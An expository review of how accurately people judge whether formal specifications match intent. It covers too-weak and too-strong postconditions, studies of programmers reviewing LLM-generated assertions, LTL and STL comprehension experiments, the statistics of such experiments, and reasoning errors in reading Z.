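# How reliably people judge whether a formal specification is correct

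## What a formal specification says and how it can be wrong

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must do, written in a notation precise enough for a tool to check the system against it. Engineers write them for compilers, operating-system kernels, network protocols and robots. The tools for this checking, called verification, range from simple run-time checks to proof assistants, which check a mathematical proof step by step. People must still decide whether the specification describes the behaviour they wanted. Researchers have run experiments on that judgement since the 1990s, first with the specification language Z and most recently with conditions written by language models.

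Ordinary words are usually too vague for a formal specification. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay for programmers, Wayne points out that calling a list "sorted" doesn't specify what the elements are or what counts as order. He makes the definition precise for lists of integers by requiring that the value at position i be at most the value at position j whenever i comes before j.

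Programmers often attach specifications to a piece of code as a contract. A precondition must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition must hold when it returns. Teaching slides from the University of Porto give a postcondition for an absolute-value function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It requires that the result is never negative, and that the result equals the input if the input is zero or more and the input with its sign reversed otherwise. The first requirement follows from the second, and on its own it would allow a function that always returns 7. Programmers call a condition an assertion when it is written in the program's own language and the computer checks it during a run.

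An invariant must hold at given points throughout a run, typically at the start of every pass through a loop. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and moves it to the end of the sorted part. Its invariant is that no element in the sorted part exceeds any element in the unsorted part. A questioner's proof in the Stack Overflow thread *selection sort in dafny* lacked this invariant, among other lines. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the verifier must establish that a loop invariant holds before the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop exits. A loop invariant is a step in the proof, so the proof fails if the invariant is wrong. A wrong postcondition is more dangerous because the verifier may well prove it.

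Postconditions describe the end of one call. For systems that keep running, engineers use temporal logics, which describe the order of events along a trace, meaning one sequence of states or events that the system could produce. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". For a given message, the formula

`G (received → F logged)`

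requires a log entry sooner or later after the message arrives. Wayne uses message logging to show how much an English requirement leaves open, and among his questions is whether the system may log a message and later unlog it. Under this formula it may. Under `G (received → F G logged)` the entry must eventually be there for good, though it can still come and go for a while beforehand. One letter separates the two formulas.

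In a proof assistant, the specification is the statement of the theorem being proved. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) specifies a sorting function f in the proof assistant Rocq by stating that, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and is in increasing order. A reader who trusts Rocq can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and the definitions of "permutation" and "in order" that it uses.

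### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation with two questions that go back to Barry Boehm. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which use definitions from a 1984 paper of his, give verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" In those definitions, validation comes at the end of development and compares finished software with its requirements. Wayne uses "validation" to mean showing that a specification does what the client wants. This sense is the relevant one for formal specifications, where validation means checking that the specification matches the intention behind it.

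A proof cannot show that a specification matches what the user intended, because it relates two formal objects, the program and the specification, and an intention is not a formal object. Lahiri (2024) concludes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a machine can check an implementation against a specification, but no algorithm can check a specification against what the user meant, because users express their intent informally. The extreme case is the Dafny postcondition `ensures true`. Any program that finishes satisfies it, and the proof is valid.

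Expert teams make subtler mistakes of the same kind. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. None was in the distributed protocols, although the researchers looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. For instance, IronFleet's high-level specification did not guarantee that a request would take effect exactly once if the network duplicated a packet. The proof was sound, but it did not establish this guarantee, which a user would probably have assumed.

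Two bugs in three research prototypes are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that verification relies on trusting the specification. According to Fonseca and colleagues, developers often review the specification by hand and then trust it to be correct, because it is generally shorter and simpler than the code. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the Fonseca paper, divides the errors that such a review can miss into specifications that guarantee too little and specifications that guarantee too much.

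### A sorting function

Both errors can occur in the specification of a function that sorts a list of integers in ascending order. An obvious postcondition is Wayne's condition that the output is in order. This is too weak, meaning that it permits behaviour nobody intended. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the condition, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order.

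A function that modifies an array in place cannot return an empty one, but it can satisfy the condition without sorting. In a Dafny exercise, Appel (2013) has students replace the body of the sorting function with code that fills the array with zeros, and then prove that the result meets the specification. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n.

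Someone who wants a tighter condition might require the output to be strictly increasing, or might just type < instead of ≤ by mistake. The specification is then too strong, meaning that it rejects behaviour people intended. For the input [3, 1, 3], the right answer is [1, 3, 3], but the condition rejects it because two neighbours are equal. The questioner in *selection sort in dafny* had defined "sorted" this way. The reply explained that swapping cannot make an array strictly increasing unless its elements are distinct, so the programmer had to decide whether to allow duplicates. Allowing them requires changing the sign to ≤, while disallowing them requires a precondition that excludes them.

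The stricter condition also doesn't fix the original weakness, because an empty list is strictly increasing too. A specification can be too strong and too weak at the same time, so making it stronger doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what was intended.

Neither attempt relates the output to the input. *Loop invariants* (2012) does this with a predicate called perm, which holds when two arrays contain the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. An English description can easily leave out the number of occurrences. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) first describes the condition as preserving all values of the original array, which a reader could take to mean only that the same values appear somewhere in both arrays. Its formal definition rules out that weaker reading by building permutations out of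 pairwise swaps, which cannot change how often a value occurs.

For the input [3, 1, 3], four candidate postconditions sort the possible outputs as follows.

| Output | In order | Strictly increasing | In order, same values present | In order, same values equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (the right answer) | accepts | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
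| [0, 0, 0] | **accepts** | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | **accepts** | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| [3, 1, 3] | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Bold marks a wrong verdict. Only the last column has none, and even that column is right only if it matches what the sort is meant to do. The University of Washington slide also mentions stable sorting, in which items with equal keys keep their original order. Stability makes no visible difference for bare integers, but it matters a good deal for a customer list that someone has sorted by name and now wants sorted by city. The permutation condition is again too weak for that list because it doesn't require stability.

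If a specification is too weak, a wrong program passes. Nothing signals the error, and the program now has a proof, which may discourage anyone from looking further. If the specification is too strong, a correct program fails, either because the proof does not go through or because an assertion halts the program on a correct output. This failure is more visible, but its cause can be hard to find. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes, a correct program with a correct specification can also fail to verify because the proof lacks a strong enough invariant or a helper lemma. So a failed proof does not show where the mistake is. Worse, a programmer who trusts the specification may change the program to fit it. For example, if the specification for a sort requires a strictly increasing list, the programmer might make the sort drop duplicates.

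### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, few programmers had to judge a formal specification, because proving code correct took so much work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Language models are getting good at writing such proofs, and Kleppmann thinks the task suits them unusually well, since the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model can try again. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review the code. He acknowledges that the difficulty then lies in the specification, and reading one still takes expertise. He still counts this as progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

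Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, builds a research programme on a similar idea in *Intent Formalization* (2026). He starts from what he calls the intent gap, the distance between what a user means and what a program does. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed entirely. A language model's code will follow one reading, and it will look fine either way. The gap has always existed in programming, but Lahiri argues that generated code widens it because the code arrives faster than people can review it and reads so smoothly that errors are harder to spot. Some developers no longer read generated code at all.

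He proposes that the model translate the informal request into specifications that a tool can check, so that people review the specifications instead of the code. A specification can range from a single test with its expected output, through a set of assertions or a full contract in a language like Dafny, to a complete description from which a tool generates the program. How complete it should be depends on how much reliability the job needs. For the duplicates request, he offers two Python assertions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result.

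These do separate the two readings, which is what he uses them for, but they also accept [1, 1, 3, 4]. They don't limit how often a number may appear in the result, so a function meant to remove duplicates could add some and still pass. This two-line specification has the same counting error as the sorting example.

Lahiri acknowledges the scheme's weak point, which is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He partly addresses this by automatically measuring two properties of specifications, soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it does not reject valid behaviour, so one that is too strong is unsound. It is complete to the extent that it rejects wrong behaviour, so one that is too weak is incomplete. His 2024 paper estimates both properties from tests. The tool takes an input with a known correct output and checks that the specification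 accepts the pair. It then corrupts the output in several ways and counts how many corrupted versions the specification rejects.

Lahiri tried this on 64 Dafny specifications that another group of researchers had labelled by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The scores agreed with the labels in the large majority of cases. One exception was a specification by GPT-4 for finding the elements that two arrays share, which the labellers had marked as strong. It required the result to contain only shared elements, without repeats, but did not require it to contain all of them, so an empty result would satisfy it. At least two more of the "strong" specifications were also too weak. These are only a few errors, and the labelling exercise was not designed to measure human error, but the labellers were researchers who work on verified code and were looking for this kind of weakness.

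Automatic scoring still requires a person to confirm that the tests are correct. In the same dataset, a copying error had left 25 as the expected cube of 5. Lahiri therefore keeps the user involved, and he lists how to design that interaction as an open problem. The design could include plain-language explanations, for example, or suggestions with a stated confidence.

The proposal therefore depends on reviewers noticing when a specification is too weak or too strong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) describe this as a key but largely unexamined assumption behind such schemes. In their experiment, programmers recognized correct assertions as correct 74% of the time and incorrect ones as incorrect only 49% of the time.

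## How experiments measure a reader's judgement

Kaufman and Murali's figures of 74% and 49% depend on their task and their definition of "incorrect". Other experiments use different tasks or count different faults as errors, so their percentages measure different things.

### The tasks

Recognizing symbols is the simplest task. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer included it in a study of students in a class on specification and verification. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports that these students interpreted Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. A symbol test shows whether people have learnt the notation, but someone can pass it and still misread the specification as a whole.

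Questions about a specification demand more of the reader, who has to work out what follows from it. But each question also shows the reader where to look, whereas a reviewer has to notice a missing condition without that hint. Understanding a text is also different from judging whether its rules are right. Carew, Exton and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary Study to Empirically Investigate the Comprehensibility of Requirements Specifications*, ran a pilot that presented the counting rules for Irish elections in their legal wording and as a Java program, which stood in for a formal notation. Comparing the two can show which version people understand better, but not whether they would spot a wrong counting rule.

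Trace matching directly tests whether a reader understands what a formula means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) showed students and researchers an LTL formula and a trace of five states, the last of which repeats forever, and asked whether the trace satisfies the formula. Software can score the yes-or-no answers, but each answer concerns a single trace, and Greenman and colleagues caution that a small change to the trace might change the responses.

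Participants also translated formulas into English and English into formulas. The formula `Red U Green` means that the green light comes on at some point and the red light stays on until then. A participant can translate it word for word as "Red is on until Green is on". Some participants believed that red must go off when green comes on, and this translation would not reveal that belief. Asking them to judge a trace in which both lights are on together does. Translating English into formulas tests writing instead of reading. In the second round of the study, students got 47% of translations into LTL wrong, compared with 23% of translations into English, so an error rate for writing is a poor guide to reading.

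An experimenter can also plant defects in a specification and ask people to find them. This shows whether readers can locate a fault, which a verdict of correct or incorrect does not. However, participants who know there are defects will search harder than a reviewer who expects none, and the result covers only the kinds of defect the experimenter thought of.

Declaring a specification valid or invalid is the task closest to what a reviewer does. Siu and colleagues used it with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time bounds and numerical quantities to temporal logic. Their participants had to consider every plan a robot could follow under the specification, rather than check a single given trace as in trace matching. A verdict doesn't include the reader's reason, so the experimenter will score an answer as right even if the reader rejected a faulty specification because of a fault it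 doesn't have.

Some researchers ask people to rate a specification's quality, but a rating shows how well someone judges only if it can be compared with an independent measure. Kaufman and Murali compared ratings with a measure of completeness based on how many deliberately introduced bugs each assertion catches. More complete correct assertions tended to get higher ratings, but the rank correlation was only 0.18. Preferences can also mislead. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer specifications written out in English to formulas, but format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

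### What the reader compares the specification with

A reader needs something to judge the specification against. Kaufman and Murali gave participants a Python function with an English description and had them assume the code was correct. A reviewer would get less help under Lahiri's proposal, where people read the specification because nobody has checked the code.

Participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues wrote formulas from English sentences, which can have more than one reasonable reading. For "Blue will turn on", the expected formula was `F(Blue)`, which holds even if the light is already on. Some participants also required the light to be off at the start, which is a fair reading of "turn on". Greenman and colleagues labelled 18 answers in the second round as reasonable variants of this kind. After rewording some questions, they found one such answer in the third round, but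 that round was also much smaller.

Siu and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a specification guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents. This goal exists independently of the specification, as a client's intention does. But a participant can misjudge a specification by misunderstanding the game, so the experiment began with practice questions and feedback.

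### What counts as incorrect

Kaufman and Murali illustrate the problem with a function that returns True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A generated assertion requires that, whenever the function returns True, the list contains two different numbers within the threshold of each other. The assertion is too strong because, for the list [1, 1] and a threshold of 0.5, it rejects the correct answer, True, since the two numbers are equal. It is also too weak because it places no condition on the answer False, so a function that always returns False would pass.

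In their experiment, an assertion counted as correct if it never rejected a right output, even if it accepted wrong ones, and participants rated its completeness separately. Siu and colleagues used nearly the opposite definition. They counted a specification as valid if at least one plan satisfied it and every plan that satisfied it won, even if it ruled out other winning plans. For translations into LTL, Greenman and colleagues required a formula equivalent to the expected one, so an answer was wrong if it allowed too much or too little.

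| Fault | Kaufman and Murali | Siu and colleagues | Greenman and colleagues, writing LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects some wanted behaviour | incorrect | valid, unless no plan remains | wrong |
| Permits some unwanted behaviour | correct, but incomplete | invalid | wrong |
| Both | incorrect | invalid | wrong |

The sorting condition that requires only an ordered output would therefore be correct by Kaufman and Murali's definition, while a robot specification with the same weakness would be invalid by Siu and colleagues'. A reader who wrongly accepts an assertion in Kaufman and Murali's study has missed a right output that it rejects, whereas one who wrongly accepts a specification in Siu and colleagues' study has usually missed a bad plan that it allows. Missing the bad plan may well be the easier mistake to make, because the reader has to imagine behaviour that nobody has written down.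 We can't tell from the two error rates, because the studies also differ in notation, participants and number of answers.

Participants may not share the experimenter's definition of correctness. In Kaufman and Murali's follow-up study, in which programmers thought aloud, one said of an incorrect assertion that "we are missing the requirement that they are all integers". That assertion was incorrect, but a reader who rejects assertions for any missing requirement will also reject ones that are merely incomplete, and the scoring counts those answers as mistakes. The separate question about completeness lets readers report a missing requirement without calling the assertion incorrect, though some may still have called it incorrect.

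### Sensitivity and bias

An experiment that uses both correct and incorrect specifications yields two error rates:

- false acceptance rate = incorrect specifications accepted ÷ incorrect specifications shown
- false rejection rate = correct specifications rejected ÷ correct specifications shown

Kaufman and Murali's more exact figures are 73.9% and 49.0%, so the false rejection rate was 26.1% and the false acceptance rate 51.0%.

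Either rate alone is easy to drive to zero. Someone who always answers "correct" never makes a false rejection, and someone who always answers "incorrect" never makes a false acceptance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell the two kinds apart from the tendency to prefer one answer. It assumes that each specification leaves the reader with an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct specifications, and that the reader accepts when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions of correct and incorrect specifications follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

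sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of correct specifications that the reader accepts, F is the share of incorrect ones that the reader accepts, and z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and is zero for a reader who can't tell correct specifications from incorrect ones. A negative c means acceptance bias.

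For Kaufman and Murali's participants, z(0.739) is 0.640 and z(0.510) is 0.025, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33. An unbiased reader with the same sensitivity would be right on about 62% of correct assertions and the same share of incorrect ones. The participants were not good at telling the two apart, and their tendency to accept assertions lowered their detection of incorrect ones further, to 49%.

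Suppose that with a reading aid, participants detect 60% of incorrect assertions instead of 49%. They may understand the assertions better, or the aid may only have made them more suspicious. If their sensitivity is unchanged, they would also accept fewer correct assertions, about 64% instead of 74%. An experiment that shows people only faulty specifications can't distinguish these explanations.

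If somebody accepts every specification, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite, so analysts usually adjust such proportions to be slightly away from 0 or 1. Pooled figures hide large differences between specifications. For a function that finds the elements common to two lists, 92% of Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted the correct assertion and 90% accepted the incorrect one. For a function called `match_parens`, only 18% accepted the correct assertion, and 18% accepted the incorrect one. Readers could barely tell the two assertions apart for either function, but they tended to accept both assertions for the first function and reject both for the second. These percentages are rough because each assertion received only about 14 answers.

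### Chance and base rates

Guessing at random between "correct" and "incorrect" gives 50% accuracy on average. Someone who always answers "correct" scores whatever share of the specifications is correct, which is 50% in a balanced experiment and 90% if nine in ten are correct. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share.

Siu and colleagues asked participants to choose between three answers, which were valid, invalid because no plan is possible, and invalid because blue can lose. Random guessing would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 50%. The average score was 45%, which is above the first baseline but below the second. The comparison is a little harsh, because participants who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

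Half of the specifications in these experiments were faulty, and in practice the share may be much lower. If one assertion in ten were incorrect and reviewers made errors at the rates Kaufman and Murali reported, about 7% of the assertions they accepted would still be incorrect. Review would have reduced the incorrect share by only about a third, from 10%. The error rates might also change, since people who rarely see a faulty specification may stop expecting one.

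### Confidence

Calibration requires confidence and accuracy on the same scale. If people state the probability that they are right, an experimenter can group their answers by stated confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

where group k contains nₖ of the N answers. People who are 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Average confidence minus average accuracy shows whether they are overconfident on the whole.

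Kaufman and Murali measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 5, and Siu and colleagues used five steps from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Neither scale gives a calibration error in the strict sense, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a claim to be right 80% of the time. Showing that people overestimate their accuracy by a particular amount would require asking them for probabilities. The ratings can still show whether people feel surer when they are right, and in both studies they hardly did. Kaufman and Murali's average ratings were between 3.98 and 4.14 for right and wrong answers to both kinds of assertion, and Siu and colleagues found a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

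### People, specifications and ground truth

People differ a lot in ability, so many experimenters have each person work under several conditions. In a crossover design, one group uses notation A and then notation B, and the other group uses them in the opposite order, with different specifications each time. Suppose that A improves scores by e and that practice adds p in the second session. The advantage for A is then e − p in the first group and e + p in the second, which averages to e. This works only if practice helps equally in both orders. If reading plain English first helps people read the formulas, but reading the formulas first doesn't help them read plain English, the practice effects don't cancel.

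Repeated answers also complicate the statistics. Ten answers from one person are less informative than ten answers from ten people, and the same goes for answers about the same specification. Kaufman and Murali handled this with random effects, in a model of the form

log-odds(right answer) = fixed effects + uᵢ + vⱼ

The fixed effects are the conditions under study, such as whether the assertion is correct. The term uᵢ accounts for the ability of person i, and vⱼ for the difficulty of item j. Without these terms, an analysis treats every answer as independent and can overstate the certainty of a result. Siu and colleagues describe an ordinary logistic regression on answers from 62 people who judged 30 specifications each. Education was a significant predictor in that regression (p = 0.014), but its rank correlation with participants' scores was not significant (p = 0.079). The two tests also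 differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about concluding that education matters.

To measure judgement in any of these ways, experimenters must know the right answers. For most of the LTL formulas that students wrote, Greenman and colleagues could check by machine whether the formula was equivalent to the expected one. They had to classify the English answers and the type of each mistake by hand. Two of them developed the categories for the formulas over eight rounds and then labelled 28 formulas independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For Kaufman and Murali's study, three researchers reviewed every assertion and removed three functions whose original implementation was ambiguous, which left 26. Mistakes in the ground truth lower the measured accuracy of good readers. If 5%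 of the labels are wrong, a reader who is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time. Such mistakes do occur, as with the mislabelled Dafny specifications in Lahiri's test.

Payment can affect both effort and bias. Kaufman and Murali gave each participant a $12 gift card and kept 86 of 106 submissions, excluding people who failed an attention check. Siu and colleagues paid $5 plus $0.67 for each right answer, with a $25 bonus for the most right answers. In Greenman and colleagues' first two rounds, students earned full course credit for any honest attempt. None of these schemes penalized accepting a faulty specification more than rejecting a good one. Siu and colleagues point out that mistakes in real validation could have legal or safety consequences, and reviewers who face those might be less willing to accept a specification.

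Experts are hard to recruit and harder to identify. Greenman et al. asked colleagues to pass a survey around their research groups, and 29 people answered it unpaid. To save time, each expert received nine questions, compared with 19 for the students. Greenman et al. chose not to ask the experts to rate their own expertise. Asking at the start might shake their confidence, and asking at the end might only measure how well they thought they had done. Siu et al. emailed formal methods groups other than their own and did ask for self-ratings. Some participants counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, so the researchers lowered ratings that the participants' written explanations did not support.

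### How many judgements are enough

Suppose that a team wants to know whether a reading aid raises the detection of incorrect assertions from 49% to 60%. One group gets the aid and the other does not. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, the usual formula gives the number of judgements per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 × 0.51 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.49)² ≈ 318

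The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A slightly different version of the formula gives 321, so about 320 is a fair figure.

That number assumes independent judgements. If each person makes m judgements and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the team must multiply it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the team needs about 448 judgements per group. That takes 90 people per group, or 180 in all. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes 141 people per group.

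Experiments can't easily ask each person for more judgements. To get five judgements of incorrect assertions from each person, a balanced experiment must ask for ten in total, and Kaufman and Murali's pilot participants began to lose attention after ten. Recruiting more people also doesn't help if the few specifications in the study happen to be unusual.

Few experiments on a specialist skill can recruit 180 people. Kaufman and Murali's analysis kept 719 judgements, or about 144 for each of their five comment conditions. By the same formula, a comparison of two conditions would reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. They found no overall benefit from explanations, but they could have missed a modest one. The 25-point gap between correct and incorrect assertions is much more secure because it is larger and is based on all the judgements, although the researchers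 had not planned to study it.

### A disputed comparison

A larger sample doesn't help if the groups differed before the experiment began. *Formal methods application* (Sobel and Clarkson, 2002) compared undergraduate teams that programmed an elevator scheduling system. One group wrote specifications in first-order logic, and the other used no formal analysis. All six formal teams whose programs compiled passed all six test cases, compared with five of the 11 other teams. Sobel and Clarkson attributed the difference to formal analysis. Their study was about writing programs rather than reading specifications, but the dispute it started applies to any comparison of trained and untrained people.

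In *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, Berry and Tichy (2003) objected mainly that the students had chosen their own groups. The formal group had volunteered for a harder curriculum and received more teaching. The two groups' similar scores on the ACT, a university entrance test, did not rule out differences in motivation or talent. On a later test of analytic questions, the formal methods students answered 36% more questions correctly than the average senior in the subject. Berry and Tichy doubted that the formal methods courses alone had produced this gap.

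They also doubted that the students were unaware of what the experimenters hoped to find. Clarkson was himself one of the students. No one recorded how the control teams worked, so those teams may have started coding without any design, in which case the study compared formal analysis with no analysis. Six test cases are very few for an elevator scheduler. Berry and Tichy reconstructed the data and found the difference significant at the 5% level, but that does not show how the programs would do on other tests. A single failure among the six formal teams would also have made the difference non-significant.

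As a remedy, they proposed teaching formal methods to everyone and randomly assigning teams to a formal or an informal version just before the task. They also proposed comparing each program's output with a trusted program's on a large number of random test cases.

Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, answered that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that others were inherent in an educational experiment. Berry and Tichy had already granted that self-selection was unavoidable, since a university can't force students to take such a course. Even so, this design doesn't support the conclusion about cause. Statistical adjustment for known differences might have helped, though Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, note that adjusted results have not consistently matched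 those of randomized experiments in empirical studies.

The same objection applies to most comparisons of experts with novices. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer errors than students, and in Siu and colleagues' study, participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher. In both cases, the people who chose to learn the subject may already have been better at logic. Experimenters can assign notation, wording and reading aids at random, so claims about their effects are easier to support than claims about the effects of training.

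## Errors of logical inference in reading Z specifications

Z is a specification notation that combines set theory with predicate logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Engineers use it to describe a system's state and the operations that change it. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) reports experiments in which trained Z users drew conclusions from short specifications. Psychologists had already found that people make systematic errors with words like "if" and "some" in ordinary language, and the experiments tested whether people make the same errors in a formal notation. The researchers reviewed twenty notations and chose Z because its syntax was stable and it had enough users to recruit.

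A Z specification consists mainly of schemas, which are named groups of declarations and conditions. One of the tasks used this schema:

```
SetColour
    ΔShapeAndColour
    ------------------------------------
    (shape = circle) ⇒ (colour′ ≠ blue)
    shape′ = shape
```

The first line names the operation. The second brings in the variables of another schema, `ShapeAndColour`, which describes the system's state. The Δ means that the operation may change this state, so each variable has two versions, such as `colour` for the value before the operation and `colour′` for the value after it. The conditions below the dividing line must all hold. The first is an implication requiring that if the shape is a circle before the operation, the colour is not blue after it. The second requires the shape to stay the same.

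The last line is needed because a Z variable brought in with Δ may take any new value that the conditions allow. Without that line, SetColour could turn a circle into a rectangle. A programmer might think the line unnecessary, since a variable in a program normally keeps its value until something changes it. The schema also does not restrict the new colour of a rectangle, which may be blue or any other colour.

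### Four inferences from one rule

Participants had to suppose that the colour after SetColour is not blue, and choose what follows about the shape before the operation. The options were that it is not a rectangle, that it is a circle, that it is not a circle, or that nothing follows. The correct answer is that nothing follows, because the schema allows both a circle and a rectangle to end up red. Choosing "a circle" is tempting, but it assumes that the rule's converse also holds.

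Logicians distinguish four inferences that people draw from an "if" rule. Two are valid and two are fallacies.

| Inference | Given | What follows | Fallacious conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The shape is a circle | The new colour is not blue | |
| Modus tollens | The new colour is blue | The shape is not a circle | |
| Denying the antecedent | The shape is not a circle | Nothing | The new colour is blue |
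| Affirming the consequent | The new colour is not blue | Nothing | The shape is a circle |

Half of the participants saw abstract tasks about shapes and colours. The other half saw tasks with the same logic but realistic content, such as a library database, a flight reservation system or a vending machine. The realistic version of the SetColour task came from a program that monitors a nuclear reactor:

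`coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)`

The sign ¬ means "not", and the exclamation mark shows that the status is an output. The rule requires that the status is not Ok if the temperature exceeds the maximum. A reader who denies the antecedent will conclude that the status is Ok whenever the temperature is within the limit. This doesn't follow, because a program that never reports Ok satisfies the rule. Both fallacies make a specification seem to guarantee more than it does, so a reviewer who commits them may accept one that is too weak. A reader who fails to draw the modus tollens inference does not notice that an Ok status guarantees a temperature within the limit, and may think that the specification lacks a guarantee it has.

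The fallacies are more defensible in everyday argument. *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) describes recent work that defends both as reasonable but fallible patterns of argument, though it argues against this view. If a reactor's status is not Ok, overheating may well be the most likely cause. That inference is useful for diagnosing a fault, but not for reviewing a specification, where the reader has to judge what the specification guarantees.

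### Matching words and plausible conclusions

Errors in the SetColour task could also come from matching bias, the tendency to treat something as relevant because a rule mentions it, even where the rule doesn't apply. Readers may choose "a circle" because the rule mentions circles. But readers who reverse the rule will choose "a circle" too, so one task can't show whether matching bias is the cause. Vinter and colleagues therefore presented each of the four inferences with and without a negation in each half of the rule, which made sixteen tasks. With abstract material, they found signs of matching bias in both fallacies, and of a preference for negative conclusions in every inference except modus ponens.

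Realistic content leads readers to draw on what they know about the world, which can help or hurt their reasoning. In the reactor task, a reader who remembers that reactors also fail for other reasons will correctly answer "nothing", but one who finds overheating the obvious explanation may choose the fallacious conclusion because it is believable, an error psychologists call belief bias. Vinter and colleagues found signs of both effects in the realistic group. Loomes and Vinter's *Formal methods* (1996) had already reported from preliminary experiments that changing how realistic or believable a specification was could make people's reasoning significantly better or worse.

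### Who took part and how often they were wrong

The 120 participants in the experiments were 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 professionals from software companies. They had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 had studied formal logic. Thirty-one rated themselves novices in Z, 54 proficient and 35 expert. The researchers balanced the abstract and realistic groups for expertise and experience. Participants worked unsupervised and without time pressure, so haste is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

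Twenty people did the implication tasks with abstract material and another 20 did them with realistic material. The abstract group answered correctly 79% of the time and the realistic group 90%, where guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Participants got 98% of the modus ponens tasks right, but only 83% of the modus tollens tasks.

The paper reports 73% correct answers for denying the antecedent and 85% for affirming the consequent, but it has probably swapped these two figures. According to its text, affirming the consequent was the hardest inference, with up to 45% of participants committing the fallacy in some versions, compared with up to 30% for denying the antecedent. The paper's statistical model also ranks affirming the consequent as the hardest. If the figures were swapped, participants affirmed the consequent, wrongly reversing a rule, in about a quarter of the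 tasks where that error was possible.

The evidence that realistic content helps is weaker than the evidence that the type of inference matters. The analysis of variance showed a clear effect of inference type and borderline evidence (p = 0.05) that the effect of content depended on the inference. The researchers report no significant overall effect of content from that analysis. They do report one from a logistic regression, but they fitted it to 640 answers from 40 people without a term for individual ability, so it may overstate the certainty of the effect. The advantage also did not appear in their other experiments, where the abstract group did better on many tasks.

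Those experiments covered "and", "or", "all" and "some". For "and" and "or", *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* reports that few of the errors known from ordinary language carried over. The formal notation helped, though reasoning was still far from perfect. The results for "all" and "some" were worse. In *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997) gave computer scientists syllogisms (arguments with two premises about all, some or no members of a group) written in Z. For example, if all manuals are in the catalogue and some things in the catalogue are on loan, it doesn't follow that some manuals are on loan, though it may seem to. They found that many of the everyday errors did carry over to Z.

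Formal notation can reduce faulty reasoning but does not eliminate it. It removes ambiguity about what "or" means, since the Z symbol always allows both alternatives to be true. Implication is equally unambiguous in Z, yet people still reverse it.

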